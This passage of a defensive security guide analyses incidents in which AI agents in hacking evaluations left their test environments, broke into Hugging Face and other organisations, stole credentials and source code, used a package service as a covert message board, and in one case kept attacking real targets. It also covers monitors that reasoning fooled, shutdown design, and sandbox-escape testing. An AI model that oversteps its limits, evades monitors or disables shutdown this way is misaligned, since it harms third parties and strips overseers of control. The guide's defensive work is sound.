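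Deleting a pod discards its memory and any files stored only in its containers, either of which may hold the key to data the agent encrypted. Pausing a virtual machine preserves both, as does copying its memory before shutting it down. But evidence can also be lost while responders wait. On 19 July someone, probably the agents, deleted agent-created pods and storage volumes 26 minutes before OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs. A company that already sends its records to a separate store loses little evidence by stopping an agent early. Its responders should also suspend any automatic deletion of logs.

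Some of the evidence may be on other companies' machines. According to the summary Schneier reprinted, Hugging Face's responders retrieved the agents' logs from the Modal container used as the launching point while still fighting the intrusion. If someone had deleted that container first, Hugging Face might have been unable to reconstruct most of the 17,613 actions it later identified.

Rebuilding a machine from clean copies is often quicker than proving that it is safe. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because the agents had scattered benchmark code that investigators couldn't distinguish from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), according to an account by Rob T. Lee published by SANS, a security training institute. Lee also co-wrote an industry post-mortem that Hugging Face's responders reviewed.

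Rebuilding a compromised service removes the intruder's programs but may leave the way in open. Agents reached the internet through OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory less than 47 hours after it came online. Before restoring access, responders therefore need to check that the old attack no longer works and what else the rebuilt service could let an agent do.

### Authority to stop and to restart

The person on call should be able to pause any agent and cut its network access without asking anyone. Restarting it should need approval from someone else who has seen the results of the investigation. Restarting has the stricter rule because a test that wrongly continues can lead to the theft of another company's credentials, while a mistaken pause usually wastes some computing time.

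Some agents are expensive to pause, such as one that processes a shop's orders. The owner of such an agent should decide in advance what the person on call may do to it, such as blocking its refunds but letting it keep answering questions. Lee also recommends that companies name a human owner for every agent and authorise shutdowns beforehand. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

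### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered |
| 27 June | An alarm about a port sweep led responders to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
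| 5 July | A second alarm led responders to signs that someone had taken over Artifactory as administrator | OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alarm reported unusual requests by Artifactory accounts | Responders began stopping runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and discovered the connection |

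The alarm on 27 June came less than a day after the agents had made themselves administrators of Artifactory. If staff had paused the run and examined the service, they would have had a good chance of finding the agents' two administrator accounts. Instead, the agents kept that access for more than a week.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes Jake Williams, one of the security advisory firm's experts, calling it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI didn't add monitoring once it knew that agents were targeting Artifactory. OpenAI replies, in effect, that the significance of the early signals is clearer in hindsight. This is partly fair, because staff expect a hacking test to produce suspicious traffic and can easily dismiss an alarm about a port sweep. But by 27 June responders also knew that agents were communicating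 through a service meant for software packages, which was not part of the test.

Staff could have used a written threshold to settle the question without understanding what the agents were planning. IANS recommends defining in advance when scanning, credential use, persistence or attempts to bypass controls become an incident. Staff would then isolate the agent in a predefined way and investigate before restoring its access. In a hacking test, almost everything the agent does will look hostile, so the threshold should depend on whether the activity stays inside the assigned target.

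The warnings also reached different groups of people. The internal team knew about the message board in May and the on-call responders knew in June, but OpenAI says its existence was still not apparent to the leaders of the July response. A shared incident record, searchable by service name, would have shown them that this was the third report about Artifactory in six weeks.

All three alarms went off on a weekend, and the worst of the attack on Hugging Face also happened on a weekend. Agents work at the same pace on weekends as on weekdays, so a company that runs them continuously needs people on call who can stop them at any hour.

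### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face's delay had a different cause. Its system correctly linked the signals of the intrusion but rated their severity too low to page the on-call team. According to ZenML, once the security team got involved, it identified the dataset software that the agents were exploiting, shut it down and cut internal network access.

Hugging Face now has high-severity signals page a responder within minutes, any day of the week, but this works only if each signal is given the right severity. Some events, such as a new privileged pod in production or a server's credential appearing at an outside address, should page someone regardless of the triage model's rating. Other alerts can rise in severity if nobody opens them within a set time, so a wrong rating delays the response instead of preventing it.

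### Comparing a 35-minute response with a 48-hour one

The agents went from their first command on a Hugging Face worker to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. If an alarm had gone off at that first command, a 35-minute response would have allowed five minutes to page someone and 30 for that person to decide and act. A 48-hour response might have meant waiting for the working week to begin.

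| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the first command |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 16:07 | First command on a worker | 0 |
| 11 July, 16:42 | **The 35-minute response takes effect** | 35 minutes |
| 11 July, 17:33 | Agents use stolen cloud credentials from outside | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| 11 July, 19:53 | Agents start a privileged pod and become root on a node | 3 hours 46 minutes |
| 11 July, 20:18 | Agents take a key to the private network | 4 hours 11 minutes |
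| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents gain administrator access to several clusters | 6 hours 36 minutes |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code | 32 hours 43 minutes |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action | 46 hours 7 minutes |
| 13 July, 16:07 | **The 48-hour response takes effect** | 48 hours |

The time of administrator access comes from noze; OpenAI puts it around midnight. Under either timeline, the faster response comes hours before the agents control a cluster, and the slower one comes after the attack ends.

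Hugging Face recovered records of 7,677 actions on 11 July, or about 320 an hour. At that rate, the agents could take about 190 actions in 35 minutes. Their total over 48 hours would have been lower than the 15,400 this rate implies, because the pace fell after 11 July. Hugging Face recovered about 12,700 actions from 11 July to the end of the attack, including those before the first command on a worker. Even so, a 48-hour response would have given the agents dozens of times as many attempts as a 35-minute response.

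The comparison assumes that the alarm comes at the right moment. Agents had already read production credentials from a worker's files at 04:38, eleven and a half hours before the first command, so even the 35-minute response would also have had to revoke those credentials. If the first alarm had come only with the privileged pod at 19:53, a response at 20:28 would have been too late to protect the private-network key but still in time to stop the agents from becoming cluster administrators.

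The break-in at OpenAI on 19 July requires less guesswork because the alarm did go off. A response 35 minutes later would have taken effect at 12:38, about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

Some thefts happen too quickly for a person to stop. Zero Hunt reports that in the Sysdig case of May 2026, the attacking agent copied out the database in 113 seconds over eight simultaneous connections. But 48 minutes had passed between the theft of the cloud credentials and their first use, so someone who learned of that theft immediately could have revoked them in time. An alarm triggered by the copying itself would have needed an automatic response.

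### Automatic shutdown and its cost

For alarms from the systems that monitor its models' written reasoning, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alarms page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Before this rule, on 27 June, the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop.

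If both periods ran to their full length, the pause would come after an hour. On the Hugging Face timeline, that would be 17:07, before the agents used the cloud credentials from outside. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and it eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases.

Whether to pause automatically depends on how often the alarm is right and what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of pausing a harmless run. Pausing is worthwhile on average if

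p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

If a breach would cost £500,000 and pausing a research run costs £500, the company should pause even if only one alarm in 1,000 is real. If the agent handles a shop's orders and pausing it costs £50,000, at least one alarm in 11 has to be real to justify a pause. The calculation assumes that the pause comes early enough to prevent the whole loss. It also leaves out the annoyance of frequent interruptions, which may lead staff to switch the system off.

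Milder actions lower C. The system could cut the affected run's outbound access immediately, pause the run if nobody responds, and leave permanent termination to a person. Pausing a 20-hour run for 30 minutes by mistake wastes very little computing, whereas ending it wastes all 20 hours. The system should also act first on the affected run rather than on every agent in the company. Otherwise anyone who learns what triggers the alarm, including an attacker who can plant text in a document, could shut down the whole service.

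Agents may also try to disable the shutdown mechanism. On 19 July, agents had administrator rights on an OpenAI cluster and had read credentials for its security tool's sensors. A shutdown mechanism that runs inside such a cluster, or relies on credentials stored there, might not work when responders need it. In guidance published after the incident, the industry body Cloud Security Alliance (2026) recommends an independent emergency shutdown for the highest-risk agents. In practice, this means running it from separate accounts and machines that no agent can reach.

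Finding everything that has to stop can take longer than stopping it. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version that was handling little traffic. It is now developing tools to find and halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task. If someone had suspected ExploitGym on 19 July, a responder with such a tool could have paused every ExploitGym run without first identifying the responsible agents.

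### When hosted models refuse to help

After containment, responders have to establish what the intruder took. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 events to review and first used Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which are commercial models hosted by their provider. Forlini reports that the models refused much of the work. The investigators had to submit real attack commands, exploit code and files used to control the compromised machines, and the provider's safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

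Providers restrict such requests because an attacker could submit the same material and ask a model to explain an exploit in order to repair it and run it again. OpenAI says it blocks potentially dangerous cybersecurity tasks before they reach the models its customers use. If users could lift the restriction by saying they were investigating a breach, attackers would say the same.

The restriction hinders attackers less if they can use other models. The security vendor ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face advertised as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Downloads don't show how many people used the models for attacks, and many of the models are probably much weaker than the best hosted ones. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models,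 and it passed its feedback to the providers.

A provider could verify security teams before an incident and give their accounts fewer restrictions. That would address the problem of identifying them, but the teams would still depend on the provider during an emergency and have to send it the attacker's data, possibly including working credentials. Lee argues that an exception process is no substitute for a tested model of one's own. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance quotes its editor, Gadi Evron, advising companies to get access to both commercial and freely downloadable models that can do security work.

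Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. The model helped investigators unscramble the stolen data and build a tool for browsing the recorded actions. Hugging Face says AI analysis took hours instead of days, and that running the model in-house kept the attacker's data, including any credentials in it, inside the company. Schmalbach points out that Hugging Face doesn't say the refusals delayed containment. They are known only to have hindered the investigation, though a slow investigation can leave stolen keys working for longer.

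### Preparing a forensic model

A model in this role needs the same checks as any other, but the material it reads is unusually dangerous. Logs of an attack can contain working exploits and text that the model may mistake for instructions. The operator should approve the exact compressed version of the model that will be used, and run it in an isolated workspace with no outbound access. The model should work on read-only copies of the logs and have no live credentials. Schmalbach adds that someone should log its use of tools and review its findings. With these limits, a hidden trigger in the model could do little beyond making it give false answers.

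A rehearsal should use realistic malicious material for which the testers already know the correct answers. For example, they could hide 100 fake secrets in a set of logs, encode half of them, and add some instructions addressed to the model. They could then measure how many secrets the model finds, how many it reports that don't exist, whether it follows the planted instructions, and what it refuses to analyse. If it finds 95 but also reports 200 that don't exist, checking the false reports will take up much of the time the model was supposed to save investigators.

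Invented findings are a particular danger here because the evidence can be misleading. Lee describes logs full of the agents' monologues alongside benchmark code that resembled real attack tools. An agent may have written that it took over a server when the attempt failed. An investigator should therefore check the model's important claims against a source the agents couldn't write to.

The test should also use as much data as a real incident would produce. If each of the 17,613 recorded actions took 1,000 tokens (units of text), the whole log would be about 17.6 million tokens. A machine that reads 2,000 tokens a second would finish in about two and a half hours, but one that reads 100 a second would need about two days. The Cloud Security Alliance compares reserving this processing capacity to keeping an incident-response firm on retainer. It also suggests exercises in which a model refuses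 to help, several breaches happen at once, or the investigation uses up tokens faster than expected.

### Telling the people affected

Notification comes last in the table, but responders should begin it as soon as they know that someone outside the company may be at risk. The first notice can be short, but it should give the times, addresses, accounts and credentials involved, name a contact, and separate what the company has confirmed from what it suspects. The recipient can then search its own logs and revoke keys while the investigation continues.

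Exchanging such details could have linked the two July investigations earlier. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation, along with an outside account that the agents had used for storage. If Hugging Face already had that address on 17 July and had mentioned it, OpenAI might have stopped ExploitGym two days before agents broke into its own cluster.

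Companies have reasons to delay disclosing an incident. Early findings can be wrong, an announcement can warn an intruder who is still inside, and a written admission can become evidence in court. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the incident and that other states asked it to preserve internal documents. These reasons apply more strongly to a public announcement than to a private warning to a company whose systems an agent has entered.

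The law is clearest for an organisation that loses personal data it holds. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, generally requires the organisation to inform the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It is less clear what such rules require of a company whose agent took data from someone else. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) treats liability for autonomous agents as unresolved, and Lee counts disclosure deadlines among the open questions.

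Reporting a breach late can do harm even if the breach itself did little. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's data portal in March, and the agent's operator doesn't tell the company until June. If the portal keeps its access logs for only 60 days, the records of the breach will be gone by then, and the portal's owner will have to rely on the operator's account of what the agent did.

A company that discovers such a breach by its own agent should therefore tell the system's owner the same day, even if it believes the agent did no harm, and ask the owner to preserve its logs.

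## Testing whether the defences hold

A company can put all these controls in place without knowing whether any of them works. In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations during hacking exercises, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the test environment. It should have had no internet access, and Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no connection. Because the two companies had misunderstood each other, the machines were online, and neither company noticed until July.

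In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. Anthropic had reached two victims by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

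Anthropic found these cases by searching the records of 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth break-in, from January, in relevant records that the search had left out. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A single web request from inside the test machines would probably have exposed the fault before the first run, because the models could reach the internet without breaking out of anything.

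### Checking isolation from the inside

Before a run, the operator can start a container with the same image, account and network settings that the agent will have. A script inside it then tries actions that the agent must not be able to take.

| Attempt | Required result | Where it could have exposed a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Open an outside website, by name and by numeric address | No connection | Anthropic's exercises |
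| Make the package service fetch an outside page | Refusal | OpenAI's tests, if the script used the right flaw |
| Request credentials from the cloud's metadata service | No answer | Hugging Face's workers |
| Search files and settings for working keys | None found | Hugging Face's workers |
| Leave a file for a second run to read | The second run can't see it | OpenAI's tests |

A failed connection can also mean that the script is broken or the outside site is down. The operator should therefore direct the attempts at a server it owns and check that nothing arrived there. The script should also try the connections the agent is allowed to make. The environment passes if every forbidden attempt fails, every permitted one succeeds, and the gateway's log contains each refused connection.

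Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation. By default, the environment can connect only to the model, and the key for that connection is kept outside the environment. OpenAI points out that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap, so checking once isn't enough. The scheduling software can run the check itself and block the agent from starting if the check fails.

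A scripted test covers only what its author thought of. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but agents succeeded about 35 hours later.

The operator also can't count on the agent to notice a fault and stop. Anthropic first said that its models had believed they were in a simulation, but later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief. When it reran parts of the Python-package case with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. A different model had stopped during its own exercise once it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns. Anthropic now wants models to be told in prompts not to use the internet, instead of being told that there is no internet access.

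### Letting the model look for a way out

A capable model can find gaps that a fixed script misses. Anthropic asks testers to have the model read the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. The model is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely. The sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Testers also confirm that the planned tasks are solvable.

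The test should last at least as long as the longest planned run. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents took between about 10 and 34 hours, so an hour of probing would be too short. The sandbox passes if no escape attempt succeeds during the full test, and if the operator has fixed every weakness the model reported and then repeated the test.

### Requests that admission must reject

To test admission control, the operator keeps a set of sample requests that each break exactly one rule. If a request for a privileged container also uses an unsigned image, the operator can't tell from a rejection which rule worked. Kubernetes has a dry-run mode that runs the checks without creating anything, so the operator can send the whole set every day. The samples should be sent from the accounts that agents and storage drivers use and cover every namespace, including exempt ones.

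One test sample should have a trusted name but the wrong contents. On 9 July an agent at OpenAI used a flaw in Artifactory to store its own container image under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. Any container started under that name could have run the agent's code, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Only a rule that checks the image's hash would reject the substitute.

Admission control passes if it rejects every bad sample for the expected reason and accepts a harmless one. On a test cluster, the operator should also switch off any external checker and confirm that agent namespaces then accept no new pods.

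### Planted keys and marked records

The operator plants fake keys as tripwires, with a different key in each place an intruder might search, so that an alarm also shows where the intruder has been. A tester then uses every key once from inside the company's network and once from outside. The test passes if each use pages someone within five minutes and the page correctly identifies where that key was planted.

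The alarm goes off only when someone uses the key, which may be long after the theft. At 19:32 on 11 July, agents found a private key for Hugging Face's code repositories and flagged it for later use. They downloaded source code about 29 hours later.

An intruder may also never try the fake key. If Hugging Face had hidden one among the 136 real keys in its shared Secret, an agent trying 10 keys at random would have had a 7% chance of setting off an alarm. With five fake keys, the chance would have been 31%.

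To test the controls on data, the operator adds invented customers with unique names and numbers to a database the agent reads. A tester then tries to get these records out by every available route, including in an email, a web address, a compressed file, an image and small pieces sent over several hours. The tester should judge the result by what reaches a receiving server outside the company, regardless of what the company's scanners report. The controls pass if no marked record arrives, the logs link every attempt to the right run, and the agent can still do its ordinary work with the invented customers.

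### Timed drills and replayed incidents

Before a response drill, a tester leaves a harmless script running in an agent's container. Every few seconds, the script contacts an outside server and makes a request with a test credential. The tester then sets off an alarm at an unexpected time, such as a Saturday night. The times of the last contact and the last accepted request show when staff contained the agent, which may be later than they thought.

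The team passes if both stop within the company's time limit. OpenAI's targets for notifying staff and ruling out false alarms imply a limit of about an hour. The drill should continue into the investigation and use real attack files. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns companies not to assume that their response tools will work on such files.

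Operators can also replay old incidents through their monitors, as Anthropic did with its three main cases. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three. Monitors that examine the model's written reasoning would have missed the Python-package case, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. At least one monitor should therefore judge an agent's actions without seeing its reasoning. Anthropic built some of these monitors after the incidents, so the replay is weaker evidence of how well they would catch attacks their developers haven't seen.

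### The Hugging Face intrusion, stage by stage

The July intrusion tested some of the same controls without anyone planning it.

| Stage | Control | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving OpenAI's test environment | Block on outbound connections | Held, then bypassed | The network refused a direct connection on 9 July, but the agent got out through Artifactory |
| Reading a worker's files | Address allowlist | Didn't cover local files | The worker returned production credentials |
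| Running commands on workers | Safe handling of dataset settings | Failed | OpenAI counts 41 workers |
| Taking a node's identity | Block on the metadata service | Absent | Hugging Face added it afterwards |
| Using that identity in the cluster | Kubernetes permissions | Held, then bypassed | Kubernetes refused one agent's requests for secrets, but others got tokens for a storage driver |
| Starting privileged pods | Admission policy | Absent | trackr.live describes root access and pods on eleven nodes |
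| Searching stores of credentials and keys | Permissions on each store | Held in part | Dubach reports 84 refused operations, but also one Secret with 136 keys that agents read |
| Changing cloud resources | Cloud permissions | Unclear | Intelliway reports no completed change, but the agents only simulated their destructive commands |
| Reading an internal database | Fixed password | Failed | Delinea dates the login to 19:59 on 11 July, and the audit log shows no writes |
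| Reaching a managed production database | Address allowlist | Held | Intelliway reports that it blocked the connection |
| Entering other clusters | Separate credential for each cluster | Absent | trackr.live reports administrator rights on two clusters within one second |
| Joining the private network | Check on new devices | Failed | Tailscale counts 181 devices enrolled with the stolen key |
| Changing a code repository | Review before merging | Not clearly tested | Someone closed the proposed change, but OpenAI doesn't say who |
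| Raising the alarm | Automated triage | Failed | The system linked the alerts but rated them too low to page anyone |
| Removing the agents | Shutdown, revocation and rebuilding | Worked, but late | The last recorded action came 46 hours after the first command on a worker |

### Did permissions limit the damage?

Permissions may have limited the damage, and detection may have ended the intrusion. The managed database is good evidence that permissions helped. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents mapped Hugging Face's production database servers on the morning of 12 July and obtained production database credentials that afternoon. If those credentials were for the managed database, the allowlist kept the agents out even though they had a way to log in.

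The 84 refusals are harder to interpret because each attempt is counted separately. An agent that tries the same locked store 20 times adds 20 refusals without making the store any safer. A single successful read, such as that of the shared Secret, can matter more than all 84 refusals.

The cloud accounts support Intelliway's claim even less. OpenAI records agents uploading a bundle of stolen source code to Hugging Face's cloud storage, so the claim can't cover stored files. The agents only simulated their destructive commands, so these would have changed nothing even if the agents had full permissions. Cloud services usually report whether a simulated command would have succeeded, so Hugging Face may be able to tell from its logs how many of the commands its permissions would have stopped.

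The damage was also limited because the agents were looking for material about a benchmark and had little reason to delete anything. Dubach notes that they had obtained write permissions, which an attacker seeking a ransom would probably have used.

Detection led to the response that removed the agents from Hugging Face, but the attack had been fading since early on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped, apparently for other reasons. The agents averaged about 320 actions an hour on 11 July, 160 on 12 July and 80 on 13 July up to the last recorded action, based on noze's daily totals. They had already taken private source code before staff shut out the remaining agents. They might have taken much more without a response, since agents at OpenAI were still breaking into systems on 19 July.

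### Three layers and one shared fault

Suppose a company has three controls against data theft and each misses 10% of attempts. If they fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Now suppose that in 5% of cases one fault disables all three, perhaps because the intruder has become administrator of the cluster they run on. The chance is then

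0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

This is about 5%, or 50 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the shared fault, so improving the individual controls barely reduces it.

| Change | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Each control misses 1% instead of 10% | 5.0% |
| Add a fourth control that the same fault disables | 5.0% |
| Add a fourth control that the fault doesn't affect | 0.5% |
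| Reduce the shared fault from 5% of cases to 1% | 1.1% |

Testing each control separately wouldn't reveal the shared fault. Even if the 10% of attacks that each control misses already includes those that exploit the fault, about 5% of attacks still get past every control. Two companies could therefore get identical test results for every control, while one lets through 50 times as many attacks as the other.

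To find shared points of failure, a tester can assume that an intruder controls each component in turn and check which defences still work. A design passes if at least one barrier and one alarm still work whichever component the intruder controls. Horatau identifies Artifactory as a shared point of failure at OpenAI. OpenAI's secrets-management service was another, because it held keys for Artifactory and credentials for the security tool's sensors.

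Agents can get past independent controls one at a time and keep what they gain, so OpenAI is too optimistic when it argues that a group of agents must "simultaneously circumvent the full suite" of such controls. On 19 July, agents became administrators of Artifactory by using signing material that earlier agents had left behind. A large number of attempts also makes a breach more likely. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the July attack had made one independent attempt with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one got through would have been about 50%. Even with independent controls, defenders therefore need to remove stolen keys and planted accounts before the next attempt can use them.

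### What benchmarks measure

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the published results on prompt injection, puts an agent in simulated settings such as a bank or an office chat. It gives the agent a user's task and plants an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read. Code then checks the final state of the simulation to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. The scores measure how well one combination of model, harness and defence handles those planted instructions. They don't show whether a cluster would reject a privileged pod or whether a network is sealed, because the simulation has no cluster or network to test.

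As with injection classifiers, testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks makes it look safer than it is, because a real attacker can keep rewording a message until one version works. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An operator should therefore give testers full knowledge of the defence and a fixed amount of time, and report both whether the testers ever got through and their average success rate.

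Benchmarks also leave out situations that nobody has imagined. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted targets and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test doesn't show what they would do on the real internet.

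### What one incident can show

The Hugging Face case proves that agents can combine these weaknesses into a serious intrusion, but not how often they do. More than half of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack, whereas Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The models, tasks and opportunities differed too much for either figure to predict the risk in another company.

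A single case also can't show whether one more control would have stopped the agents, because they might have found another route. It doesn't test controls that the agents never encountered. The reported cases are also a skewed sample, because an attack that a firewall stops in the first minute rarely gets a detailed report and an attack that nobody notices gets none.

breached.company, a site that covers security breaches, counts four independent accounts of the July intrusion, from OpenAI, Hugging Face, the METR and Redwood Research team, and Artifactory's maker JFrog, and finds that they corroborate one another on the forensics. That agreement makes the main sequence of events credible, but the accounts share some of their evidence and cover different questions.

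Operators should also base their tests on more than one incident. OpenAI's agents needed previously unknown flaws to get online, but Anthropic's models used a connection that somebody left open. An operator that planned its tests only around the Hugging Face case might spend weeks searching its package service for flaws and never check whether an agent can open a website.
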